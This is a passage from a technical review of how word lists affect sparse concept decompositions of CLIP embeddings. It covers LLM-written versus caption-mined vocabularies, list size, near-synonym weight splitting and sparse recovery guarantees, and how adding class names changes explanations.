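The hypernetwork was trained on GPT-3's phrases and had to predict suitable weights for the others, so the drop shows how well its predictions carry over and isn't evidence that the newer language models wrote worse lists. With the same lists, the size of the drop also depended on how the classifier selected concepts. When Du and colleagues replaced its selection method with a fixed cut-off that kept the 30 most effective concepts, switching from GPT-3's ImageNet list to DeepSeek's lowered accuracy from 75.22% to 15.07%, twice the loss with the original method.

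Du and colleagues also report that the model adapted to a new list after fine-tuning for one pass through the training images. Comparing the quality of the lists would require training a separate model on each from the start. SpLiCE has no trained weights that depend on particular words, so changing the list would not hurt it in the same way. It would hurt a classifier trained on the concept weights SpLiCE produces, because each of the classifier's inputs corresponds to a specific vocabulary entry.

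Even so, before the hypernetwork could use the new lists, Du and colleagues had to shift and rescale the new text vectors to match the mean and spread of the old ones. As with SpLiCE's centring, the vector used for a phrase then depends on the other phrases in its list.

### How much the source itself explains

*CI-CBM* (2026) reports a swap that avoids this problem because the model is trained with each list. The model adds new classes in stages, and its initial concepts come from either GPT-3 or the knowledge graph ConceptNet. GPT-3's concepts raised accuracy over ConceptNet's by less than one point on TinyImageNet, 1.3 to 2 points on CIFAR-100, and 35 to 42 points on CUB's bird species. At the largest gap, accuracy was 66.1% with GPT-3 and 23.8% with ConceptNet.

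Oikarinen and colleagues had found the same contrast between everyday classes and birds. Almost any reasonable source has enough suitable terms for everyday objects, so swapping sources changes little. A source's missing terms matter more for specialised images. The gap between GRACE's two lists on Flowers102 may be a milder case of this, although size and training also differed.

*Concepts in Motion* (2025) asked GPT-5 five times for concepts with which to classify videos, using the same prompt but requesting a distinct set each time. Test accuracy varied only moderately between the five lists. A small difference between two sources is hard to interpret if each list comes from a single run, because two lists from the same language model may differ by as much.

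The researchers also note that dataset-specific concepts tend to raise accuracy. This seems to contradict Bhalla and colleagues, who found that a list not tailored to any task worked better. The results probably differ because a trained classifier only needs features that separate its classes, while a decomposition has to account for the whole image vector.

There is only weak evidence that LLM-written lists are worse because a language model wrote them. In SpLiCE's ablation and in the comparison with common English words, the LLM-written list was probably several times shorter and covered only the classes of one dataset. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that GPT-3's ImageNet concepts did worse than noun phrases from captions, but those lists also differed greatly in size. On videos, GRACE performed nearly as well with a list from GPT-5.4 as with one based on human descriptions. A decisive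 test would compare mined and LLM-written lists of the same length and subject range, treat class names the same way in both, and allow the same number of words per image.

Two word lists that score equally well can still produce different explanations. SpLiCE did equally well on CIFAR100 with words from MSCOCO and from LAION, but LAION's captions contain many brand names and web phrases that MSCOCO's annotators would seldom write. For a digital clock, the LAION list might give "casio g" and the MSCOCO list "clock" and "numbers", though the vectors rebuilt from either list could lead to the same prediction.

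Comparing the chosen words with human descriptions can reveal such differences. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* does this with MSCOCO photographs. Its method picked concepts and verbs for each photograph, and GPT-4o mini turned these words into captions. The researchers tried both the 20,000 common words and Label-free CBM's ImageNet list as concepts, keeping the verbs the same. With the ImageNet list, CIDEr, a score for agreement with human captions, was lower, falling from 17.0 to 12.0 with one classifier and from 18.6 to 12.9 with another. This is unsurprising, since MSCOCO's pictures often show people and ImageNet's classes mostly do not. METEOR, another such score, rose by 0.2 points with both classifiers, so the result depends partly on the metric.

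The common words also led to confusion between the duck called a drake and the musician Drake. Such errors were reportedly much less severe with Label-free CBM's list, although its LLM-written concepts gave lower accuracy. The wrong associations made up only about 0.01% of the total prediction score, so removing them would make the explanation more sensible but hardly affect accuracy.

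## How vocabulary size and near-synonyms affect the result

A longer list is more likely to contain the right word for an image, and adding words raises accuracy, but by less as the list grows. A longer list is also more likely to contain near-synonyms. These are nearly interchangeable in the decomposition, so a very small change in the image can change which one a reader sees.

### How much accuracy more words buy

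In 2024, Bhalla and colleagues varied the length of their word lists while keeping the method the same. They decomposed CIFAR100 images using the 5,000 and the 10,000 most common words from LAION captions, then repeated this with words from MSCOCO captions. The shorter lists matched the longer ones on cosine similarity between the reconstructed and original embeddings, but gave lower zero-shot accuracy.

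The steady cosine is unsurprising, because doubling even a set of random directions improves the best match only slightly. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a given vector has a cosine of about 0.163 among 5,000 random directions and about 0.170 among 10,000. Accuracy depends more on which words are in the list. The second 5,000 words are rarer than the first and may well include some CIFAR100 class names. Without "kangaroo", the solver would have to approximate that class with the names of other animals.

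Yamaguchi and colleagues tested a much wider range of vocabulary sizes with their zero-shot concept bottleneck model, which rebuilds each image vector from phrases and then picks the class name closest to the rebuilt vector. The table gives its accuracy on ImageNet with phrases from GPT-3 and from four caption collections. The last column gives the average similarity between an image and its ten most heavily weighted phrases, measured with SigLIP, a separate model that compares images with text.

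| Source of the list | Entries | Accuracy (%) | SigLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, from class names | 4,000 | 59.18 | 0.541 |
| Flickr30K | 45,000 | 61.52 | 0.554 |
| CC3M | 186,000 | 62.38 | 0.590 |
| YFCC15M | 2.20 million | 62.45 | 0.638 |
| CC12M | 2.58 million | 62.42 | 0.624 |
| All four caption sets | 5.12 million | 62.70 | 0.650 |

Going from 45,000 phrases to 186,000 added 0.86 points of accuracy. The next step, to 5.12 million, made the list 27 times longer and added 0.32 points, or about 160 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. (An appendix gives 62.68% for CC3M, which would make the last gain almost nothing, but the average that the paper reports over twelve datasets works out only with 62.38%.)

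As the word list grew, SigLIP similarity kept rising after accuracy had levelled off. A bigger list contains more phrases that match CLIP's vector by chance, but a chance match in CLIP is unlikely to recur in a separately trained model. The extra phrases therefore probably describe the pictures more closely, although both models learned from web text and may share some odd associations.

These figures don't separate the effect of a list's size from that of its source, because the shortest list is also the only one from a language model. YFCC15M's phrases did slightly better than CC12M's on both measures, although there are fewer of them. The result also depends on the method. With the GPT-3 list, CDM, a concept bottleneck model trained on ImageNet's labels, reached 62.52%, compared with 59.18% for the untrained method. The 4,000 concepts evidently carry enough information to separate the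 classes, but a method needs training to use it.

The gain from a larger vocabulary also depends on the images. On bird species, accuracy rose from 46.70% with Flickr30K's phrases to 51.75% with all four sets, but on cat and dog breeds it rose only from 85.46% to 85.95%. Flickr30K's everyday captions may already contain enough terms for pets, while the names and markings of 200 bird species appear only in far larger collections.

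### A different list for every image

This method's regression chooses among only the 2,048 phrases closest to each image, whatever the size of the full list. That is about half of GPT-3's 4,000 concepts, but only one in 2,500 phrases from the largest list. Lengthening the list therefore replaces the more distant of these phrases with closer ones, but doesn't increase their number.

Retrieval also changes what a missing phrase means. If SpLiCE gives "sofa" no weight, the word was included in the regression but did not improve the fit. In the retrieval method, "sofa" may never have reached the regression, because thousands of phrases about white dogs were more similar to the image as a whole. Phrases for small or secondary objects are the most likely to be excluded this way. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried between 128 and 2,048 candidates and found that accuracy and computing time both rose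 with the number. They stopped at 2,048 because their search software allows no more on a graphics processor.

The explanations behind these accuracies are also long, with over 200 phrases per image, because the researchers chose a penalty that leaves more than 10% of the candidates with a non-zero weight. They also allow negative weights. With that many phrases, almost any list can come close to a 512-dimensional vector. The lists would probably differ more if each image could have only 20 phrases.

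### Changing size without changing source

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) isolates size by drawing random subsets from a single list of 4,751 concepts. The researchers trained their model, EZPC, on each subset, repeating every size below the full list with three random seeds. They then measured how often its predictions on 100 ImageNet classes agreed with CLIP's:

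| Concepts | Agreement with CLIP (%) | Accuracy on classes not used in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 69.1 | 56.4 |
| 500 | 81.0 | 64.2 |
| 1,000 | 89.1 | 68.3 |
| 2,000 | 91.7 | 68.9 |
| 3,000 | 92.6 | 69.0 |
| 4,751 | 92.9 | 69.0 |

Most of the gain came before 1,000 concepts. Beyond 3,000, accuracy no longer changed and agreement with CLIP rose by only a third of a point. Part of the early gain may have little to do with what the words mean, because the CLIP model in this test has 1,024-dimensional embeddings, and 250 or 500 concept vectors can't span that space.

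The curve flattens at a much smaller vocabulary than SpLiCE's results suggest, since SpLiCE still gained accuracy between 5,000 and 10,000 words. A likely reason is that SpLiCE is sparse, using only 5 to 20 words per image. A model that can combine thousands of concept scores can make up for a missing "kangaroo" with many weak clues. SpLiCE has less room to do this, so it benefits more from having the exact word.

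The choice of words also matters more when the list is small. On ImageNet, Shi and colleagues compared subsets chosen by ranking the concepts with random subsets of the same size. The ranked subsets did better when they were small, but their advantage shrank as the subsets grew. The researchers conclude that coverage matters most once there are enough concepts. Adding concepts helped more on CUB's bird species, where their full list has 370 concepts, than on ImageNet. They add that such tests measure how relevant a list is to the task and do not establish that each concept score represents its concept.

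Some methods can't use a long list. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* looks for combinations of concepts that account for a model's prediction, and the number of possible combinations doubles with every added concept. Its vocabulary has to cover most images but be short enough for the search to finish within a time limit. With SpLiCE, a long list mainly makes the explanation worse.

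### How two synonyms share a weight

Suppose that "sofa" and "couch" have atoms with a cosine of 0.9 and that λ is 0.2. The image's similarity to "sofa" is 0.60 and its similarity to "couch" is 0.58. If both words get a positive weight, SpLiCE's weights satisfy two equations:

sofa weight + 0.9 × couch weight = 0.60 − 0.2 = 0.40

0.9 × sofa weight + couch weight = 0.58 − 0.2 = 0.38

The solution is 0.31 for "sofa" and 0.11 for "couch", so the explanation seems to favour "sofa" three to one, although the image is almost equally similar to both. Small changes in the similarities have large effects:

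| Similarity to "sofa" | Similarity to "couch" | Weight of "sofa" | Weight of "couch" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

If the similarities are swapped, the weights swap too. This can happen between two image vectors with a cosine of 0.996, so two nearly identical photographs of one room might get different leading words. In the last row, "couch" gets no weight because its similarity is below 0.56.

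Subtracting and adding the two equations gives a general rule for two words that both have positive weights. If their similarities to the image are s₁ and s₂ and their atoms have cosine c, then

difference between the weights = (s₁ − s₂) / (1 − c)

sum of the weights = (s₁ + s₂ − 2λ) / (1 + c)

If the embeddings of "sofa" and "couch" have a cosine similarity of c = 0.9, the difference between their weights is ten times the difference between their similarities to the image. A small change in those similarities can therefore change each weight a lot while barely changing the sum. Because the sum is much more reliable than either weight alone, it is better to add the weights of near-synonyms before comparing the decompositions of two images.

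SpLiCE's rule of removing entries whose text vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.9 reduces the problem. If the remaining atoms have cosines up to about 0.7, as estimated earlier, differences grow by a factor of 3.3 instead of 10. In the example, "couch" would then keep some weight until its similarity fell to 0.48.

A concept with many synonyms can also look less important than it is. Suppose five words for a sofa each have a similarity of 0.60 to the image and a cosine of 0.9 with one another. Each gets a weight of 0.087, though one of them alone would get 0.40. A reader who looks only at the top few words might see "lamp" with a weight of 0.10 and miss the sofa, although its five words have a combined weight of 0.43.

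Synonyms also complicate editing, because a concept deleted under one name can remain under others. Bhalla and colleagues removed information about glasses from CelebA portraits by setting the weights of both "eyewear" and "glasses" to zero. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. To remove land backgrounds from pictures of birds, they had to delete "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every bigram containing "forest".

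### When only one short explanation fits

The theory of sparse recovery, which studies how to find the few terms that make up a signal, offers a guarantee against such ambiguity. It depends on the coherence μ, the largest cosine between any two atoms, ignoring signs. Elad's theorem, as stated in *Multiple Suboptimal Solutions for Prediction Rules in Gene Expression Data*, concerns a vector that is exactly a sum of k atoms. That sum is certain to be the shortest possible if

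k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

At μ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.06, so the guarantee covers only one-word explanations. Two-word explanations require a coherence below 0.33, and ten-word explanations require one below 0.053. A single pair of synonyms in the list, such as "sofa" and "couch", is enough to break these limits, even for a photograph of a whale, where neither word is relevant.

No list of 15,000 entries could do much better. *Identification-While-Scanning of a Multi-Aircraft Formation Based on Sparse Recovery for Narrowband Radar* uses the same inequality to work out how many aircraft a radar can tell apart, and combines it with the Welch bound, the lowest coherence that N vectors in d dimensions can have:

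μ ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

For 15,000 atoms in 512 dimensions, the lower bound on coherence is about 0.043. At that coherence, the recovery guarantee would cover up to 12 words. But the atoms would have to be spread out almost perfectly evenly to reach the bound, and word embeddings are not. Even 15,000 random directions would have a coherence of about 0.25, at which the guarantee covers only two words.

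These limits describe the worst case, and explanations longer than the limit can still be unique. Requiring non-negative weights also helps. *Recovering Non-negative and Combined Sparse Representations* (Ramamurthy, Thiagarajan and Spanias, 2013) proved that below the same limit, only one set of non-negative weights rebuilds the vector exactly, so no penalty is needed to find it. The proof requires a direction with positive similarity to every atom.

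SpLiCE's centred atoms never meet this requirement. As shown earlier, a sum of them with positive weights equals zero, so their similarities to any direction, weighted the same way, also add up to zero and cannot all be positive. Without a penalty, every vector the list can rebuild would have infinitely many non-negative decompositions, so SpLiCE needs its penalty, which favours a small total weight, to choose among them.

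With the penalty, the exact condition for recovery is weaker than the coherence limit. Donoho and Tanner found it, and *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ₁-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (2013) restates it. The condition concerns the solid shape whose corners are the atoms and the origin. Choosing the smallest total weight recovers every non-negative sum of up to k atoms if and only if every set of k atoms forms the corners of a face of this shape. This means that, for every such set, a flat surface touches those k atoms and leaves all the others on the same side as the origin.

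The solver can miss the chosen entries when another entry lies between them. Suppose the atoms for "red" and "car" have a cosine of 0.2, and the atom for "red car" points exactly halfway between them. An image equal to "red" plus "car", each with a weight of 1, also equals "red car" with a weight of 1.55. The solver picks the single phrase because its total weight is 1.55 rather than 2. SpLiCE's rule against bigrams that resemble the average of their words would remove "red car" from the list. "Sofa" and "couch", which have a cosine of 0.9, don't cause this problem for an image that is exactly "sofa" plus "dog". If the three atoms don't lie in one plane, only one combination of them equals that image.

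The weaker condition can allow much longer explanations. *Non-negative Sparse Recovery at Minimal Sampling Rate* (2024) notes that recovery is possible with only twice as many dimensions as terms, which would allow 256 words in a 512-dimensional space. *Robust Nonnegative Sparse Recovery and the Nullspace Property of 0/1 Measurements* (2016) cites a similar result for certain lists of vectors built from waves, even though vectors with neighbouring frequencies can be almost parallel. Word vectors lack this regular arrangement, and testing every set of ten words from a list of 15,000 would take more than 10³⁵ checks.

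Checking whether one finished decomposition is unique is much easier. In SpLiCE's solution, every chosen word has a similarity of exactly λ to the remainder, the part of the image vector that the weighted sum leaves unexplained. The solution is unique if every other word has a lower similarity to the remainder and none of the chosen words' vectors is a combination of the others. In the last row of the sofa table, the solution is unique, but "couch" has a similarity of 0.55 − 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.19 to the remainder, only 0.01 below the λ of 0.20. Publishing such near misses alongside an explanation would warn readers that the choice of word was close.

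The recovery theorems above assume that the image vector is exactly a sum of atoms, but SpLiCE's reconstructions leave a large part of most image vectors unexplained. Even a unique decomposition may change when that unexplained part changes slightly.

### Removing near-synonyms

One remedy for near-synonyms is to let the regression discard them. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared plain linear regression with lasso, which adds the same kind of penalty on total weight as SpLiCE. The ten most heavily weighted phrases for an image had an average SigLIP similarity to one another of 0.7425 with plain regression and 0.5552 with lasso. For a West Highland white terrier in a coat, plain regression gave "wheaten terrier mix", "white wheaten dog", "dog costume", "dog coat" and "animal coat". Lasso kept "white wheaten dog" and also included "modern sofa", which describes the background.

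The penalty reduces the number of synonyms in an explanation but doesn't make the choice among them more stable, as the sofa example shows, where the penalty is already included. Elastic net, which the researchers mention as an alternative, adds a further penalty on the squares of the weights. If this raises the coefficient of each word's own weight in the two equations from 1 to 1.1, the weights change from 0.31 and 0.11 to 0.25 and 0.15, and they respond half as strongly to a difference in similarity. However, "couch" is then more likely to stay in the explanation alongside "sofa", taking up one of the few words a reader can take in.

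Another approach is to remove synonyms from the word list before using any images. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this to name the features of a CLIP model trained to produce sparse embeddings. It takes the first word from each synonym set in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and adds the 20,000 most common English words to cover informal language, for a total of 98,619 entries. Adding common words can bring back synonyms, such as "sofa" and "couch". WordNet also doesn't show which words have similar CLIP embeddings, and a decomposition selects words by their embeddings.

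*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) keeps related words in the list but changes the vectors that represent them. It arranges concepts in a tree, such as WordNet's, and represents each one by the difference between its vector and that of the broader concept above it. The vector for "poodle" then represents what distinguishes poodles from dogs in general, and the method explains a picture of a poodle by following the branch from the top of the tree down to "poodle". If "dog", "poodle" and "terrier" all have cosines of 0.9 with one another, subtracting "dog" from the other two lowers the cosine between them to 0.5. This makes the breeds easier to separate, but readers must interpret each entry as a difference from its parent.

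*From Weights to Concepts* favours similar words instead of keeping them apart. Its greedy solver scores each candidate partly by its average similarity to the words already chosen. Choosing one word for red therefore raises the score of other words for red, which produces groups with an obvious common theme. This suits the paper's aim of naming one direction in CLIP's weights. The same rule would be less suitable for decomposing a whole photograph of a dog and a sofa, because after choosing a word for the sofa it would favour another word for the sofa over one for the dog.

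### Pruning a list by its geometry

Peirone and colleagues measured how much near-synonyms affect GRACE, their trained decomposition method. For each ImageNet class, they took the 25 most active concepts and counted how many of their 120 clusters of related LAION terms these concepts came from. The median was 16 clusters, and it fell to 9 without the network that adjusts each concept's similarity to the image. The clusters are broad, so two concepts from the same cluster need not be synonyms, but the adjustment does spread the explanation over more subjects.

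They also tested how far they could shorten their list of 2,139 verbs and nouns from video descriptions. They first used singular value decomposition, which finds the main independent directions in a set of vectors, to count the directions needed to account for a chosen share of the list's total variation. A second algorithm then picked that many words, each time taking the one with the largest component that the words already chosen did not cover. Keeping 90% of the variation left 343 words, and keeping 50% left 79.

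To see what was lost, the researchers used ConVisBench, a set of 610 pairs of videos that people had rated for similarity in their main action, subjects, objects, location and order of actions. They compared the human ratings with the similarity of the two videos' concept weights. The table gives the rank correlation, multiplied by 100, and the share of the total weight that falls on a video's 50 strongest concepts:

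| Entries | Correlation with human ratings | Weight on the top 50 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,139 | 56.3 | 73% |
| 343 | 51.4 | 99% |
| 79 | 42.1 | 100% |

Peirone and colleagues conclude that a few well-chosen concepts retain most of the quality. That is fair for the 343-word list, where removing 84% of the words reduced the correlation by less than a tenth. It is harder to accept for the 79-word list, where the correlation fell by a quarter. The shorter lists give more compact explanations, since with the full list over a quarter of the weight lies outside the top 50 words.

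The procedure uses the directions of the word vectors, not the words' meanings, so it can keep an odd term because its vector is unusual and drop a common word whose vector several others can together approximate. The remaining words may therefore rebuild the vectors well but be awkward to read. However, merging terms by meaning reduced the correlation by a similar amount. It was 51.0 with the 700 groups of the dataset's own taxonomy, about the same as with the 343 words the algorithm picked.

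Merging the terms had a much smaller effect on finding the right video for a sentence. Accuracy fell from 82.08% with all 2,139 terms to 81.35% with the 700 groups when the wrong answers came from other videos, and from 36.06% to 35.43% when they came from the same video. The extra 1,439 terms brought the concept weights noticeably closer to human judgements of what the videos had in common, a benefit that testing only on retrieval would have mostly missed.

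## Single words, phrases and class names

A decomposition can't be more specific than the terms in its list. One list might have only "bird" and "water" to describe a photograph, while another of the same length has "red-breasted merganser" and "estuary". When a list has terms at several levels of specificity, the solver's penalty on total weight often favours one specific noun over several general words.

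### Why "lemon" can replace "yellow" and "fruit"

A small calculation shows when SpLiCE would let "lemon", the example Bhalla and colleagues give, stand in for "yellow" and "fruit". Suppose the atoms for "yellow" and "fruit" are at right angles, the image vector is an equal blend of the two, and λ is 0.2. The weights after "lemon" joins the list depend on how similar its atom is to each of the other two:

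| Similarity of "lemon" to each word | Weight of "lemon" | Weight of "yellow" | Weight of "fruit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |

The image is the same in every row, and it contains nothing specific to lemons. "Lemon" enters the decomposition once its similarities to the two words add up to more than 1. In the last row it replaces both words, because its weight of 0.79 is smaller than their combined weight of 1.01. A yellow plum could come out as "lemon" if its vector happened to be such a blend.

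SpLiCE sometimes represents a class with several words instead of a single noun. For ImageNet's dalmatians, it returned words for dogs and words for black and white spots, which Bhalla and colleagues note together describe a dalmatian. They don't explain why it didn't return the breed's name instead. The name may have been missing from the word list, or its atom may have matched the photographs poorly.

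Pruning can also remove the more specific of two similar terms. *From Weights to Concepts*, which introduced the SITH method for describing directions in CLIP's weights, criticizes SpLiCE's similarity limit because it can erase distinctions such as that between "cherry red" and "scarlet red". This loss probably matters little when describing a photograph of a tomato, but it matters more when naming a direction that encodes one shade of red.

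### Where the nouns come from

Nouns dominate SpLiCE's decompositions, which Bhalla and colleagues take as a sign that both CLIP and the decompositions centre on objects. It is hard to tell how much CLIP contributes, because the word list and the penalty would also favour nouns.

Common caption words are probably mostly nouns, so a solver that picked entries at random would also return mostly nouns. The result would show a preference for nouns only if they made up a larger share of the decompositions than of the list, and Bhalla and colleagues don't discuss that comparison. Adjectives and verbs also had smaller weights, which the make-up of the list can't explain but the penalty can, since a noun like "lemon" takes weight away from "yellow".

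A test on photographs of cars suggests that CLIP encodes at least some attributes well. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed pictures from Stanford Cars, a dataset of models from 1991 to 2012, and followed the weights of "yellow" and "convertible" from year to year. Both weights generally stayed close to the true shares of yellow cars and convertibles. The result for "yellow" is the clearer evidence that CLIP encodes attributes, because "convertible" is also a noun for a type of car and its weight could have followed the true share even if CLIP registered only objects.

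There is also some evidence that the models themselves are biased towards objects over actions. Peirone and colleagues compared scores from SpLiCE's weights with people's similarity ratings of the video pairs in ConVisBench. The rank correlation (multiplied by 100) was 62.1 for the main objects and 51.3 for the main action. They also used the original embeddings to compare each video with the other's caption, which gave 57.5 for objects and 51.1 for actions. That test uses neither a word list nor a penalty, so at least part of the gap between objects and actions must come from elsewhere. The video model may not be the only other source, since comparing machine-written captions with one another gave 55.1 for objects and 52.1 for actions with the best captioning model. Ratings of actions may be harder to predict.

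Most likely, all three causes contribute. Decomposing the same images with a list that has equal numbers of nouns, verbs and adjectives would isolate the effect of the list. Removing nouns that imply a colour or an action would help show whether the adjectives and verbs gain weight without them.

### Adding the class names

SpLiCE's vocabulary of one- and two-word entries has no names for many of the animals in ImageNet, such as the red-breasted merganser, a kind of duck. When Bhalla and colleagues added ImageNet's labels to the vocabulary, zero-shot accuracy rose significantly. They show the gain as a separate line in a chart but don't give a number in the text.

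A gain is to be expected, because the test uses those same labels. It shows that the plain list lacked directions needed to tell the species apart. It doesn't show that the explanations improved, and they may well have become less informative, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose λ is 0.2 and an image of a merganser has these similarities to four entries:

| Entry | Similarity to the image | Weight without the label | Weight with the label |
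|---|---|---|---|
| "red-breasted merganser" | 0.70 | not on the list | 0.50 |
| "duck" | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0 |
| "crest" | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0 |
| "lake" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The label's atom has a cosine of 0.8 with "duck" and 0.4 with "crest". "Duck" and "crest" have a cosine of 0.2 with each other, and "lake" is orthogonal to all three. Once the label has its weight, the unexplained parts of "duck" and "crest" are too small to justify the penalty for including either. The decomposition therefore keeps "lake" but describes the bird only by its name, which doesn't explain why CLIP recognised a merganser.

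Leaving a class's name out of the word list can produce a better description. SpLiCE represented the curly-coated retrievers in ImageNet with "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Bhalla and colleagues observe that these terms fit the breed, which is a black retriever with poodle-like fur. A reader who has never heard of the breed could picture it from these terms, but might not be able to from its name alone.

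SITH removed class names for a similar reason. To find attributes relevant to a classification task, it decomposed the text vector of each class name into ConceptNet terms, and any name left on the list could have matched itself. It then used the remaining terms to choose which directions in CLIP's weights to strengthen or weaken. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures and from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft, while random changes lowered it slightly. The gains are small, but they suggest that a decomposition without the label can still contain useful information about the class.

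The choice also affects published comparisons. In *SCoCCA*, Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026) learn concept directions from paired image and text embeddings, match each direction to an ImageNet class, and use SpLiCE as a baseline. For every dataset, they added the class names to SpLiCE's 15,000 entries, so their SpLiCE scores come from a vocabulary that includes the correct labels. They describe this addition as part of the original method, but in the original SpLiCE paper it is a variant for ImageNet.

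Even so, those scores are low. On 500 ImageNet classes, SpLiCE's accuracy with the smaller of two CLIP models was 0.37, or 59% of that model's own 0.63. Peirone and colleagues tested SpLiCE with a LAION list on all thousand classes, using a CLIP model of the same design, and it kept 69% of CLIP's accuracy. Adding labels should have helped, so some other setting must have outweighed their benefit. The penalty is the obvious candidate, because Gordon and colleagues do not state which λ they used for SpLiCE.

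One of Gordon and colleagues' tests requires class names in the word list. They set the weight of an image's own class to zero and measured how far a trained classifier's probability for that class fell. With the larger CLIP model, it fell by 0.20 for SpLiCE and 0.87 for SCoCCA. They interpret a large fall as a sign that a concept captures its class, but differences between the word lists may also contribute to the gap. SpLiCE may still have weight on "hound" or "puppy" after "beagle" is set to zero, while SCoCCA has a single entry for each class.

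It is better to leave class names out of the word list when explaining images, unless the aim is to find out whether the class can be identified from the embedding. Researchers measuring accuracy should report results with and without class names.

### Merged verbs, separate verbs and a list from GPT-5.4

Granularity is easiest to study when one list is a coarser version of another. Peirone and colleagues came close to this with their two lists of video terms, one of which merges related nouns and verbs, such as "mop" and "scrub". They also tried a third list, made by asking GPT-5.4 for an exhaustive set of concepts that might appear in videos of human activities.

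The table sets the third list's results beside those of the other two. It gives two measures of rank correlation with the human ratings in ConVisBench, both multiplied by 100, and the accuracy on EgoMCQ, the test of finding the right clip for a sentence, which offers five clips per question:

| Vocabulary | Entries | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Accuracy, different videos (%) | Accuracy, same video (%) |
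|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged terms | 700 | 51.0 | 36.2 | 81.35 | 35.43 |
| Separate terms | 2,139 | 56.3 | 40.1 | 82.08 | 36.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 414 | 52.3 | 37.1 | 80.28 | 34.76 |

The correlation was higher with separate terms, but it could have been lower, because the method compares weights entry by entry and ignores what the words mean. A video with all its weight on "mop" and another with all its weight on "scrub" would count as completely different, as if the second had shown singing. Merging the verbs would make the two videos identical, while people would probably rate their similarity somewhere in between. The separate terms may have done better because GRACE spreads its weight over related words, so two cleaning videos overlap even when their strongest verbs differ.

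Accuracy on EgoMCQ varied by less than 2 points between the three lists. This test uses the rebuilt vectors, and combining the vectors for "clean", "floor" and "water" may give a result close enough to mopping. Separate terms added only 0.63 points when all five clips came from the same video, although fine distinctions might be expected to matter most there because the person and the room stay the same. The original embeddings scored 37.64% on these questions, where guessing would give 20%, so they contained little fine detail for any vocabulary to preserve.

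The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of granularity. Peirone and colleagues describe the longer list in one place as all the verbs and nouns in the captions and in another as the most frequent quarter of them. If the second description is right, the merged list may cover rare activities that the longer one omits. The lists also differ in length, but length can't be the only factor, because GPT-5.4's 414 terms gave a slightly higher correlation than the 700 merged ones. That margin is 1.3 points, from one reported result per list, which is too little evidence to prefer either list. The GPT-5.4 list shows that someone without millions of human captions can get a usable vocabulary from one general request, with no class names in the prompt.

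### Whole sentences

Some researchers use full-sentence descriptions instead of words, though mainly to label directions found by other means. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* first finds a set of directions in the image embeddings and rotates them so that each image depends strongly on only a few. It then labels each direction with the descriptions whose text vectors score highest along it. Replacing the descriptions would change only the labels, whereas a new word list in SpLiCE also changes the directions, the weights and the reconstruction.

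The paper's sentence labels can be informative or badly wrong. One direction picks out photographs of butterflies at flowers, and its labels include "Close-up of butterfly feeding on a flower". Another picks out screws, but its labels mention drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a screwdriver set. Apparently no sentence about screws scored higher, so the method selected sentences about other long, thin objects and tools. A list of common words would very probably have included "screw". The paper acknowledges that its interpretations depend partly on the quality and scope of the available descriptions.

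These sentences came from *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), in which Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt presented TextSpan. This method describes attention heads, the parallel units within each layer of CLIP's image encoder, by matching their outputs on many images with a pool of 3,498 descriptions written by ChatGPT. Some heads have labels with a clear theme, such as "Timeless black and white", "Vintage sepia tones" and "Soft pastel hues", which all concern colour. Another head's labels, "Precise timekeeping mechanism", "An image of Andorra" and "thrilling sports challenge", have no obvious theme.

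*From Weights to Concepts* tested whether TextSpan's explanations were coarser than SITH's because of its pool of sentences. It ran TextSpan with the original sentences and again with ConceptNet's terms, and used a model that can process images to rate how well the labels fitted the best-matching photographs. The paper found TextSpan's explanations coarser with both pools, so the sentences can't be the whole reason. TextSpan assigns one set of labels to an entire head, which may do several things at once, while SITH describes separate directions within the head.

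The paper also rebuilt SITH's directions from different vocabularies. ConceptNet gave the highest cosine similarity at every number of words tested, ahead of TextSpan's sentences, SpLiCE's list and WordNet. The paper attributes the sentences' lower similarity partly to their content, since they summarise scenes and rarely isolate one attribute. That is plausible, but ConceptNet also has 1.35 million entries, almost 400 times as many as TextSpan. A fair test would compare a few thousand words with the same number of sentences.

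Another disadvantage of using sentences as entries in a decomposition is that each one combines several claims. If "butterfly feeding on a flower" received a high weight, a reader could not tell whether CLIP had responded to the butterfly, the flower or both. SpLiCE's decomposition of the monarch butterfly images in ImageNet had a separate entry for "lilac flowers", so Bhalla and colleagues could check that entry by itself. They found purple flowers in nearly half of the validation photographs.

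### What a phrase adds to a sum of words

With short entries, the solver has to combine words to express a compound concept. *From Weights to Concepts* gives the example of a direction that represents a red apple, when the list has "red" and "apple" but no entry for "red apple". Choosing only the nearest word loses either the colour or the fruit. Taking more of the nearest words may not help. If "red" is slightly closer than "apple", the next nearest could be "scarlet" and "crimson", which are close for the same reason. A solver that builds a sum first subtracts what "red" explains, and the remainder then points towards "apple".

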